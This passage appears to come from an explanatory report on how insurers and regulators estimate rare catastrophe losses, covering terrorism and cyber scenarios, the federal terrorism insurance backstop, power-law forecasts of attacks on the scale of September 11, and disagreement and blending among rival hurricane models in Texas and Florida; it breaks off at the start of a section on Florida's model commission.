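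A scenario loss is an estimate of what insurers would pay if a particular attack happened, and an auditor can check much of it against the policies. To set a price, insurers must also estimate how often the attack would happen. The scenario loss for the Newark attack is $1.5 billion, which adds about $15 million a year to the industry's average loss if the attack would happen once in 100 years, but about $150,000 if it would happen once in 10,000 years. Studying Newark's buildings more closely won't show which frequency, and therefore which price, is right.

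The office has also used a probabilistic model for cyber attacks. One exercise combined data from 61 insurers with a simulated ransomware attack on a widely used operating system. Its 10,000 simulations produced an average annual loss of about $239 million, a 100-year loss of $3.3 billion and a 1,000-year loss of $49 billion. The office compares the scenario with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which caused an estimated $60 million in insured losses. As with CyberShake, running many simulations does not test the assumptions behind them. If such attacks are half as common as the model assumes, the $3.3 billion loss has a return period of 200 years instead of 100.

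From 2003 to 2025, American and foreign insurers earned about $64 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, excluding captive insurers, which companies set up to cover themselves. That is roughly the cost of one event like September 2001, before adjusting the premiums for inflation or accounting for expenses and investment income. If such an event happens once every 200 years on average, the premiums were more than enough. If it happens once every 20 years, they were probably about right or too low. Twenty-five years without such an event are compatible with both rates.

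### Insuring a risk without a tested frequency

Insurers can limit their losses without knowing how often attacks happen. After September 2001, the simplest way was to exclude terrorism from policies. Federal law now requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism coverage in most major lines, although customers can usually decline it. But state law requires workers' compensation to cover terrorism, with no upper limit on the insurer's liability. Reinsurance for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks remains scarce.

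Insurers can also limit accumulation. A company that could survive a $200 million loss might refuse to insure more than that within any 250-metre circle. The limit relies on exposure data and a damage radius, both of which the company can check. It can still fail if an attack damages a larger area or several attacks happen on the same day, so the company may test scenarios with larger or multiple attacks.

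For losses beyond what private insurers can bear, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The Treasury secretary must first certify an event as terrorism, and covered losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would share them with the government as follows:

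Deductible: 0.20 × $1 billion = $200 million

Insurer's share of the rest: 0.20 × $500 million = $100 million

Government's share: 0.80 × $500 million = $400 million

None of these terms requires an estimate of how often attacks happen. The deductible depends on premiums, and the government recovers its money after an attack through surcharges on commercial policies. If the industry's own payments fall below a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must collect 140% of the amount subject to mandatory recovery. The Act also stops federal payments once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing beyond that point, so policyholders bear the rest of the loss.

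The formula can distribute costs unevenly. In the Newark scenario, the government would pay about two-thirds of captive insurers' losses but nothing to the larger domestic insurers, because their losses would stay within their deductibles. Scenario tests can reveal such effects before an attack.

No certified attack has ever triggered the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The Act expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House voted 373–15 to extend it for seven years (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The House bill would also change the certification process, but not how insurers and the government share losses. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. The House majority leader then scheduled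 a vote on the Senate bill for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*). If the House passes that bill unchanged, it will go to the president.

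## Estimating the chance of mass-casualty attacks from smaller ones

Insurers' terrorism models take the frequency of large attacks mainly from expert judgment. A few researchers have tried to estimate it from data instead. Large attacks are rare, but terrorists have carried out thousands of small ones. If the sizes of attacks follow a regular pattern, researchers may be able to use the small ones to estimate how often to expect a large one. Seismologists similarly use frequent small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones.

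### The sizes of past attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of 28,445 attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006, of which 9,101 killed someone. The deadly attacks killed about four people on average. But as the death toll rose, the number of attacks fell slowly and steadily, roughly following a power law. Above some minimum death toll m, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is then:

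P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Clauset and colleagues estimated it at 2.38 for attacks with 12 or more deaths, so each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 24 times rarer. To show how heavy a power law's tail is, they calculate that if Americans' heights followed one with roughly the same average as now, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

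The September 11 attack on New York, which the database lists with 2,749 deaths, lay close to the fitted line. Clauset and colleagues concluded that, statistically, large attacks are not fundamentally different from small ones. They found similar patterns for different weapons and for rich and poor countries, though with different exponents.

They also proposed what they call a toy model of how the pattern could arise, in which deadlier attacks take longer to plan and so give the authorities more time to stop them. In a simplified version with invented figures, equal numbers of plotters aim to kill 10, 20, 40 people and so on. Each doubling takes another year of planning, and the authorities stop 62% of the remaining plots each year. Each doubling of the death toll then makes attacks about 2.6 times rarer, which gives a power law with an exponent of 2.4. If attacks arose this way, small ones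 would provide information about large ones.

*Rare Events* (2009), a report to the US Defense Department by the scientific advisory group JASON, considered whether this kind of extrapolation could be useful. JASON wrote that nobody can validate a model for predicting events that have never occurred. A model that covers both small and large attacks can at least be tested on the small ones, but the tester must still assume that both have similar causes. JASON warned that there would be no way to know if this assumption was false.

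### Clauset and Woodard's estimate

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from RAND-MIPT, a later version of the same database.

They first chose the threshold m, because a power law does not fit the smallest attacks. If an exponent of 2.4 applied to every deadly attack, only 4.0% would have killed ten or more people, but 7.5% did. Their program tries each possible threshold, fits a curve to the attacks above it, and keeps the threshold with the smallest gap between the fitted and actual distributions. That threshold was usually about 10 deaths, which left 994 attacks.

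The next step was to fit the exponent by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the data most probable. For n attacks with death tolls xᵢ, the continuous version of the formula is:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

They then used resampling to account for uncertainty. A computer drew 13,274 attacks at random from the record, allowing repeats, fitted a new curve and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. It did this 10,000 times. The average of the results was the estimate, and their spread gave the 90% range.

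Clauset and Woodard also fitted a log-normal distribution and a stretched exponential, whose tails eventually fall faster than any power law's. Clauset and his colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but in later tests on the tail it fit neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the power law.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
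| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen for each sample | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

They concluded that the size of the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier, because every estimated probability was well above 1%, the cutoff they had suggested for an unlikely event.

The ten-year forecast also required an estimate of the number of future attacks. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the forecast used three scenarios for 2012 to 2021.

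| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 94% | 82% | 64% |

JASON had calculated a chance of only about 7% over a decade, using nearly the same probability per attack. It assumed the average rate since 1968, about 240 deadly attacks a year, instead of the 2,000 in the status quo scenario.

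### Sensitivity to the exponent

A simpler calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. With 994 attacks of ten or more deaths and an exponent of exactly 2.4:

Chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749: (2,749 / 10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385

Expected number: 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38

Chance of at least one: 1 − e^−0.38 ≈ 32%

Clauset and Woodard give the same 32% in an appendix. The chance drops to 12% with an exponent of 2.6 and rises to 69% with an exponent of 2.2.

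If the threshold of 10 is correct, the data determine the exponent fairly precisely, with a standard error of about 0.04. But in 15% of the resampled datasets, the program selected a threshold of 4 or 5, and the exponent averaged 2.21. The published exponent has also changed since 2005, when Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* estimated it at 2.21 for deaths, using data up to 2004 and a threshold of 8.

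The effect of the threshold is even larger for attacks in developed countries, which made up 5.3% of the data. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3% chance of an attack as large as September 11 in those countries when the program chose the threshold, but 22% when they fixed it at 10.

Better data handling does not necessarily make estimates converge. In a 2011 blog post, *What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?*, Clauset started from JASON's historical estimate of 23%. The estimate rose to 33% when he fitted the large attacks separately and used more data, then to 40% when he allowed for uncertainty in the exponent.

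### Does September 11 predict itself?

Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 from the data before making their historical estimates, because otherwise the attack would have influenced the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. Clauset and Woodard put September 11 back for the forecasts because it preceded the period being forecast.

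Including the attack with 2,749 deaths would have barely changed the simple calculation above, so the result is not circular in this sense. Adding it to the other 994 attacks lowers the exponent from 2.40 to 2.39 and raises the chance from 32% to 33%.

Even with the September 11 attack removed, the data still reflect its consequences. Most of the data come from the years after 2001, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which might not have happened without the attack. Clauset and Woodard also fitted the curve to attacks from before 1998 and estimated 48%, with a range of 31% to 61%. The earlier data exclude those wars, but they cover mainly international attacks, which have a heavier tail than domestic ones.

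### Which curve fits the largest attacks?

The *Annals of Applied Statistics*, which published "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events", printed six responses to it in 2013. The most damaging criticism concerned the shape of the tail of the distribution.

Mohler (2013) pointed out that the method for choosing the threshold largely ignores errors among the very largest attacks. The method compares cumulative shares. If the data and the fitted curve each put at most 4% of attacks in the extreme tail, they can differ there by at most four percentage points, even if the curve makes the very largest attacks ten times too common. For attacks with explosives, he fitted a second power law to the 43 attacks above about 80 deaths. This reduced the estimated chance of an attack the size of September 11 from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the second curve was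 only moderate (p = 0.07), and he chose its starting point by eye.

Reich and Porter (2013) used the generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that can have a heavy tail, a light tail or a fixed maximum. They also left the September 11 attacks out of the fit.

| Attacks included | Number | Chance of an attack as large as September 11 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
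| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | About 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

Reich and Porter doubted that all 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were comparable to September 11. They compared the problem to estimating extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where most rain falls in ordinary thunderstorms but the extremes come mainly from tropical storms. A curve fitted to rainfall from thunderstorms could give badly wrong estimates for tropical storms. They thought the fit was better at the higher thresholds.

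The third fit implies that no attack can kill more than roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people, and it gives September 11 a negligible probability. Since September 11 happened, either the curve is wrong or some other process produced the attack. If another process did, the 33 attacks cannot be used to estimate how often it will produce another one.

The power law fits the middle of the range well. With an exponent of 2.4, about 102 of the 994 attacks would be expected to kill more than 50 people, and 102 did, not counting September 11. About 39 would be expected to kill more than 100, and 33 did. About three would be expected to kill 600 or more, and only September 11 did. These comparisons are mostly calibration, because Clauset and Woodard fitted the exponent to the same attacks.

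The good fit also doesn't rule out very different curves. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. Seismologists have found that it fits some earthquake catalogues slightly better than a pure power law. Multiplying the power law above by a taper of e^((10 − x)/1,000) reduces the expected number of attacks with more than 100 deaths only from 39 to 36, which is closer to the actual 33. But it reduces the chance of an attack as large as September 11 from 32% to about 2%.

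In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can overfit when few attacks remain above the threshold, and that a simple curve offers some protection against this. Reich and Porter themselves found that the power-law estimates changed much less with the threshold. But this stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an inflexible curve can give a stable answer simply by being unable to bend to fit the largest attacks.

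Clauset and Woodard also favored the power law because it was the only one of these curves with a published mechanism for large attacks. This is a weak reason to trust the power law for the largest attacks. Clauset and his colleagues designed their toy model to reproduce the pattern, so the pattern is not an independent test of the model. The model also allows for an upper limit on attack size.

### Independence, changing rates and data

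The calculation also treats each death toll as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, but terrorists sometimes coordinate attacks. If the expected number of attacks on the scale of September 11 is 0.38, the chance of at least one is 32% if they occur independently but 17% if they always come in pairs. Clauset and Woodard answered that their method does not require independence and could include correlations if researchers understood them. Schoenberg thought the assumption was reasonable for describing broad trends but noted that a power law can appear whether or not attacks are independent, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

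Gill (2013) argued that the data cover several different eras. Domestic terrorism in western Europe declined after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while attacks by Chechen groups became common after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clauset and Woodard acknowledged that the distribution is unlikely to stay the same over the long term, but thought it was stable enough for a worldwide estimate over 40 years.

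White (2013) illustrated the risk of relying on history with the assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed by 1901. White calculated that a forecaster in 1902 who looked at the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one. Terrorism is also hard to forecast because, as Schoenberg noted, people may act on a forecast and so make it come true or prevent it.

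The number of attacks affects the forecast as much as the curve does. Mohler fitted a model in which the rate of attacks drifts around a long-term average, and forecast 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths in 2012–2021. This supported the status quo scenario of about 1,650.

The estimate also depends on the database. Clauset and Woodard repeated theirs with the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007, and got 53%, with a range of 12% to 85%. This database uses a broader definition of terrorism and includes a 1994 massacre of 1,180 people in Rwanda that RAND-MIPT omits. Even within RAND-MIPT, the exponent for deaths rose from about 2 to about 2.5 after 1998, when the compilers began to include many more domestic attacks.

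Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the resampling method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six tests, ranges that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In the worse case, each simulated dataset had only about 75 attacks above the threshold, compared with 994 in the real data, so the published ranges may be more reliable than that test suggests. The other failure is more worrying, because the simulated data came from a slightly different curve and the method tended to make the tail too heavy.

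### The record since the forecasts

No terrorist attack killed 2,749 or more people between 2012 and 2021. In the status quo scenario, the chance of no such attack was 54% under the power law, 69% under the stretched exponential and 81% under the log-normal. If the three curves had been considered equally likely beforehand, the absence of an attack would have changed their probabilities to about 26%, 34% and 40%. An earlier forecast is just as hard to judge. According to Physics World's *Global terrorism follows a power law*, Clauset and Young's 2005 results suggested that an attack comparable to September 11 could happen within seven years. None did, but an event that happens once every seven years on average has a 37% chance of not happening in any given seven-year period.

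Counting smaller attacks would be a better test. If 1,650 attacks each killed ten or more people, a power law with an exponent of 2.4 implies that about 66 of them killed at least 100 and about seven killed at least 500. A researcher could repeat this calculation with the actual number of attacks since 2008, which would test the shape of the tail without a forecast of the attack rate. The comparison would need a consistent definition of terrorism, and the RAND-MIPT project stopped collecting data soon after the period Clauset and Woodard studied.

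Later studies have fitted power laws to more data, but they do not settle which curve is right or help much in judging whether the largest attacks are rarer than a power law implies. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that deaths per attack in cities from 2002 to 2014 also followed a power law, and gives the exponents for two randomly chosen cities. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to deaths per event in those two wars. It relies on a theory in which groups of fighters merge and split, and does not compare the power law with other curves or assess how well it fits.

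### When small attacks are a poor guide

Seismologists can use physics to help estimate how large an earthquake could be, but researchers have no comparable physical theory of how many people a terrorist group could kill. Earthquakes cannot release unlimited energy, as JASON noted, so their power law must break down at some size. Seismologists disagree about whether the largest earthquakes have the same causes as small ones, but they can map faults and study how rock breaks. Even so, Japan's mapmakers set the maximum too low before the Tohoku earthquake.

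The limit probably depends on the weapon. Clauset and Woodard's separate power law for knives gives about a 1% chance of a knife attack as deadly as September 11 over the 40 years, although the worst knife attack in the 2007 data killed or injured 107 people. Mohler doubted that knives or guns could kill as many people as the power law allows. If such limits exist, extrapolating from ordinary attacks will overstate the risk from those weapons.

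Extrapolation can also understate the total risk. Suppose ordinary attacks follow the fitted curve exactly, but a terrorist group also carries out a far deadlier nuclear attack once in 200 years on average. There would be an 82% chance of seeing no nuclear attack in 40 years, and data on thousands of bombings and shootings would provide no evidence of the danger. JASON gave nuclear terrorism as an example of a component of the risk that may be missing from the data.

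Even small biological attacks are scarce. In their 2007 study, Clauset and colleagues found only 19 chemical or biological attacks that had killed or injured anyone. The nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, and they warn that this count is too high. They fitted an exponent of 1.5, which would make an attack ten times as large only about three times rarer. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 at 2% for 1968–2007, with a range of 0% to 9%, but give no separate figure for biological attacks.

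JASON suggested adding hoaxes, threats, attempts to obtain restricted materials and failed attacks to these data, then checking whether they correlate with successful small attacks. But groups may hide their activities or exaggerate their abilities. Even a strong correlation would not show that the people who make threats or carry out small attacks are the ones who could carry out a large one.

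## Disagreement between rival catastrophe models

Researchers who fit different curves to data on the same terrorist attacks can get very different answers. Insurers have a similar problem with hurricanes, because several companies sell models of the same storms. An insurer can run two or more of these models on its own policies and compare the results. Widely different results mean that at least one model must be wrong, but similar results don't show that the models are right, because they may all share the same error.

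The best-known hurricane models come from Moody's, which owns RMS; Verisk, which owns the former AIR Worldwide; and Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), whose model descends from EQECAT's. Other developers include Karen Clark & Company (KCC), Impact Forecasting (part of the broker Aon) and Florida International University, whose model is public. The companies compete for the same customers and keep many details secret, so users mostly compare results rather than methods.

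A fair comparison runs each model with the same buildings, policy terms and settings. The settings require the user to decide, for example, whether to count flooding from storm surge and whether to use the long-term average rate of hurricanes or an outlook for the next few years.

### Four models of the Texas coast

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives four models' loss estimates for one portfolio. The association is an insurer of last resort for coastal property, and covered 292,858 structures at the end of November 2025. The estimates are yearly totals for hurricanes and severe thunderstorms. They exclude storm surge and use near-term storm rates.

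| | Verisk | RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $491 million | $413 million | $345 million | $325 million | 1.51 |
| 50-year loss | $4.9 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.5 billion | 1.39 |
| 100-year loss | $8.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $5.9 billion | 1.46 |
| 250-year loss | $13.0 billion | $11.1 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.3 billion | 1.41 |
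| 1,000-year loss | $22.4 billion | $21.0 billion | $15.9 billion | $14.6 billion | 1.53 |

The disagreement looks larger when expressed as a frequency. In Verisk's model, losses reach $8.5 billion once in 100 years on average, while interpolating between Cotality's figures gives about once in 210 years. Texas law requires the association to have enough funding to cover a 50-year loss, so the choice of model changes the requirement by up to $1.4 billion.

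The ratio between the models' estimates is only slightly higher for the 1,000-year loss than for the 50-year loss, even though the record contains very little evidence about the rarest years. This suggests that the models extrapolate in similar ways.

Vendors' loss estimates can also diverge when they revise their models. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Impact Forecasting's estimate of average annual loss rose by 9%. Its model version stayed the same, so the increase came from changes in the insured property. Verisk and Cotality both released new versions in that period, and Verisk's estimate rose by 19% while Cotality's fell by 1%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest of the four vendors' estimates rose from 1.30 to 1.51.

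### Florida, Chile and individual places

*Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar presentation, compares four models that Florida had approved, including one from the engineering firm Applied Research Associates (ARA). Each vendor ran its model on the same statewide set of homes, using 2007 data. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Model | 100-year loss | 95% interval | Average annual loss, historical storms | Average annual loss, simulated storms |
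|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 50.6 | 48.4 to 52.7 | 2.84 | 3.62 |
| RMS | 47.5 | 25.8 to 74.5 | 2.67 | 3.47 |
| EQECAT | 56.3 | 17.9 to 103.2 | 3.26 | 3.99 |
| ARA | 62.1 | 43.0 to 145.7 | 4.13 | 5.28 |

The four vendors' best estimates of the 100-year loss are fairly close, but their uncertainty intervals differ greatly in width. AIR's interval is so narrow that it excludes the other three vendors' best estimates, while the top of EQECAT's interval is almost six times the bottom. The vendors evidently counted different sources of uncertainty.

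ARA's average annual loss is 55% higher than RMS's with historical storms and 52% higher with each vendor's own simulated storms. The simulated catalogues therefore add nothing to the gap, as one would expect if the vendors take their hurricane rates from the same record. The gap seems to come mostly from how the models turn a storm into wind and damage.

Other comparisons give wider ranges. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) cites a 2014 report by Mao in which estimates for a 250-year Florida hurricane ran from $54 billion to $151 billion. The three leading vendors disagreed about the range as well as the average, so these extremes may reflect uncertainty within each model as well as disagreement between models.

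Three vendors' estimates of the 250-year loss for an insurer in Chile differed by up to 60%, or $2.5 billion. Styles (2016), in *Hazard validation of vendor catastrophe models with application to reinsurance*, describes how a reinsurer investigates such differences. Analysts first check each model's earthquake rates against the historical record, then compare maps of shaking. In the Chilean case, one model's map showed shaking on bare rock, while another's was already adjusted for soil. The analysts did not know what ground conditions the third assumed. They still had to compare the ground-motion models and damage formulas, and they had three months for the whole project.

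Model results tend to differ more for a single place than for a whole state, where some of the differences cancel. At a 2006 conference in Bermuda, Karen Clark, then head of AIR, said that results might differ by only 10% or 20% in some areas but "by a factor of five or more" in others, according to PropertyCasualty360. The vendors there also argued about Hurricane Katrina, which had cost insurers roughly $60 billion the year before. Hemant Shah, the head of RMS, considered the loss extreme but the storm fairly ordinary. Clark thought the storm was unusually wide for its intensity, but gave losses of that size a return period of only about 30 years.

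No comparison of this kind appears to be public for terrorism models.

### What the spread measures

Suppose that each model's estimate is the true value plus an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. Subtracting one estimate from another removes the true value and leaves the difference between the errors:

Variance of the difference = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

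The expected variance between models is half of this:

Expected variance between models = s²(1 − r)

Suppose each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r is 0.8, the expected variance between the models is a fifth of s², so their estimates spread by only about 45% (√0.2) of the typical error, s. Comparing the models does not reveal an error that they all share.

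Shared error also limits the benefit of averaging. The error of an average of n models has this variance:

Variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The table gives standard deviations as a percentage of one model's typical error.

| Correlation between errors | Visible spread | Error of a four-model average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 98% |

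The four estimates of the 100-year loss in Texas average $6.7 billion, with a standard deviation of about $1.3 billion. The standard error of that average would be about $0.6 billion if the errors were independent, but about $2.6 billion if the correlation between them, r, were 0.8. Nobody can tell from the four estimates which standard error is closer to correct, because finding r would require knowing the true losses.

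Several facts suggest that r is high. Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Reference Model Version 4.0* (2023) lists HURDAT2, a public record of Atlantic hurricanes since 1851, among its data sources, and other vendors rely on the same history. If 25 severe hurricanes had struck a stretch of coast in that time, chance alone would give their estimated rate a standard error of about 20%, and every model fitted to the record would have the same error. Modelers also read the same research and move between companies. Clark, for example, led AIR before founding KCC. In Florida, the models must meet the same approval standards, which may make them more alike.

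The spread between models can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose three current models estimate a loss at $5.0 billion, $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion, and a fourth, which predates a stricter building code, estimates it at $9 billion. The standard deviation is $1.9 billion with the old model and $0.2 billion without it. But a user needs a specific reason to drop a model, since an outlier may be the first to include new evidence.

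Rival models can also appear to disagree because they were run with different settings. In the 2014 presentation, switching from long-term to near-term hurricane rates raised the average annual loss by 14% in one of AIR's models and 40% in one of RMS's. If an insurer compared AIR's long-term result with RMS's near-term one, part of the gap would come from the different rate assumptions rather than from a disagreement about the same quantity.

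### How large is the whole error?

Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* cites an estimate the broker published in 1999. For a national insurer's hurricane losses at return periods of 100 years or more, the true value had a 68% chance of lying between 50% and 230% of a model's estimate. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a 95% range, which is what people often expect, would run from about a quarter of the model's estimate to nearly five times it.

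This is far wider than the spread between the Texas models. If the 1999 range applied to that portfolio, the spread would imply a correlation of about 0.95. The comparison is rough because Guy Carpenter thinks that the models have improved since 1999 but that estimates for smaller regions are more uncertain.

Vendors' loss estimates after disasters provide more direct evidence of shared error. Powers reports in *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* that these estimates are more often too low than too high worldwide, as are AIR's and RMS's estimates for US hurricanes. If the vendors' errors were independent and centred on the true loss, their estimates would be too high about as often as too low. Some of the missing losses come from things the models leave out, such as landslides, cars and yachts. Sometimes modelers have not extrapolated far enough, as with the magnitude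 9 Tohoku earthquake. Powers thinks the tendency to underestimate also has deeper causes.

Vendors get much better results when they reconstruct past storms. Moody's RMS (2023) says its modeled losses for the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020 are within 10% of the industry's. The modelers already knew those losses, so the close agreement may partly reflect calibration.

A model's total can also be accurate when its estimates for individual storms are far off. In the 2014 presentation, RMS's estimates for eleven Florida hurricanes added up to $74.7 billion, only 3% below the adjusted actual losses of $77.1 billion. But the average error was 34% across the presentation's ten comparisons, one of which combined two storms. The estimate for Hurricane Ivan was 73% too low. Like the projections for Hurricane Andrew, neither the total nor the individual comparisons test the model's estimate of how often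 storms occur.

### Averaging the models

Insurers call combining several models "blending", and they commonly do it in two ways. Severity blending averages the losses at each return period. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of exceeding each loss, usually by drawing half the simulated years from each of two models.

Severity blending and frequency blending give essentially the same average annual loss, but they can differ for rare events. In one example from the 2014 presentation, two models put the 10,000-year loss at $94 million and $254 million. Severity blending gives $174 million, and frequency blending gives $192 million. The frequency-blended figure is close to the more severe model's 5,000-year loss, because losses that large almost never happen in the milder model. At the 100-year level, the two methods' results differ by only 1%.

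Analysts also have to choose how much weight to give each model. According to the presentation, the rating agency A.M. Best normally takes a straight average when a company supplies several models' results, but accepts other weights if there is evidence for relying more on one model. Such evidence is hard to get for rare losses. An insurer can find the model that best fits its own claims, but most of those claims come from ordinary storms, and the same model may estimate a 250-year loss poorly.

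The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) weights six models by the rank of their loss estimates rather than by a judgment of their quality. The fund, a state body that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, orders the models from the lowest expected loss to the highest and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Suppose five models put the expected loss at $1 billion and the sixth puts it at $2 billion. A straight average would be $1.17 billion, but the fund's weights give $1.05 billion. Reducing the sixth model's influence helps if that model is wrong, but moves the estimate further from the truth if the other five share an error. The public cannot check how far apart the six models are, because the vendors treat each model's results as confidential.

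The Texas windstorm association's actuary combines models with historical data. *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (Murphy, 2026) expresses expected hurricane losses as a share of premiums. Verisk's model gave 44.6%, RMS's 40.2%, Impact Forecasting's 34.5% and Cotality's 31.9%, an average of 37.8%. A separate estimate, based on 60 years of insurance losses and 175 years of hurricane counts, was 32.7%.

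Murphy gives the two methods equal weight. The models alone would support a 6% cut in rates, the historical data a 13% cut, and the combination a 9% cut. The historical estimate is a useful check because it does not depend on the models' damage formulas, though it relies on much the same record of storms. Murphy notes that the association attracts riskier properties than the industry as a whole, which affects the modeled losses but not the industry data, so the gap between the two estimates is not necessarily due to model error.

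### Florida's averaging rule and the convenient model

Until 2023, insurers in Florida had to choose a single accepted hurricane model when they filed residential rates. Some in the industry complained that relying on one model could skew the result, Insurance Journal reports. A 2023 law let insurers average the results of several models.

The *Rate standards* section of the Florida Statutes now allows insurers to use a straight or weighted average of two or more accepted models. An insurer must use the same average throughout the state and provide an actuarial justification for any weights. The section titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* forbids insurers to modify or adjust the accepted models in a rate filing.

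The statewide rule stops an insurer from using whichever model gives the highest rates in each county. With six accepted models, though, an insurer could still use any one of them or any of 57 straight averages of two or more. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026) proposed a stricter rule for the catastrophe fund, requiring it to average the results of every accepted model.

An insurer has a reason to choose a model with high loss estimates if it wants higher rates, or low estimates if it wants to hold less capital. The 2014 presentation quotes the rating agency S&P, which argued in 2011 that showing investors several models would help to address this "model shopping". Choosing a model this way can produce a large bias even if the models are right on average. If the results of four equally good models vary around the true loss with a standard deviation of 20%, the lowest will be about 21%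 too low on average.

### Charging for disagreement

Experiments with insurance professionals have found that they charge more when the probability of a loss is uncertain. Many actuaries do this with a rule of thumb, such as adding 25% to the premium. Dietz and Niehörster use a formula that links the extra charge to the capital an insurer needs to avoid ruin:

Premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital required

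In a simplified example, one model estimates the 200-year loss on a contract at $400 million and another at $800 million. An insurer that holds capital equal to the average, $600 million, at a 10% cost of capital adds $60 million to the premium. A more cautious insurer gives the higher estimate seven-eighths of the weight, so it holds $750 million and adds $75 million. Dietz and Niehörster find that an insurer that blends the models before calculating how much capital to hold can be acting as if it had little aversion to uncertainty about which model is right, or even preferred it.

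One study priced cover for about five million Florida homes using 15 sets of hurricane rates in one RMS loss model. The total premium ranged from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion. This range leaves out any error in the loss model's damage formulas, because all 15 calculations used the same ones. A charge for model uncertainty based on how much models' results differ will be too small if the models share most of their errors.

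Shared errors also matter to the whole insurance market, because a flaw in a popular model can make many insurers underestimate the same losses. Cundy, in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, describes a simulated insurance market in which companies could use one to four models. With four models instead of one, uninsured risk halved and 20% more insurers survived. The benefit depends on the models failing in different ways, so four models fitted to one storm record would probably provide less protection than four independent models.

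Almost all insurers in Bermuda relied on just two vendors, AIR and RMS, according to the study. Dickie Whitaker, who runs Oasis, an open-source modeling platform, blamed the cost of getting several models approved under the European Union's Solvency II rules. The EU's insurance regulator rejected this criticism, though it was looking at wider use of open-source models. It said supervisors should judge the quality of the models as well as their number.

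## State approval of catastrophe models in Florida and California

Florida insurers can base homeowners' rates on any hurricane model that a state commission has accepted. The commission has accepted several, even though their loss estimates differ. It publishes its standards and much of each review, and these records give a good idea of what a regulator can learn about a model without waiting centuries for enough hurricanes to test it.

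### The Florida Commission

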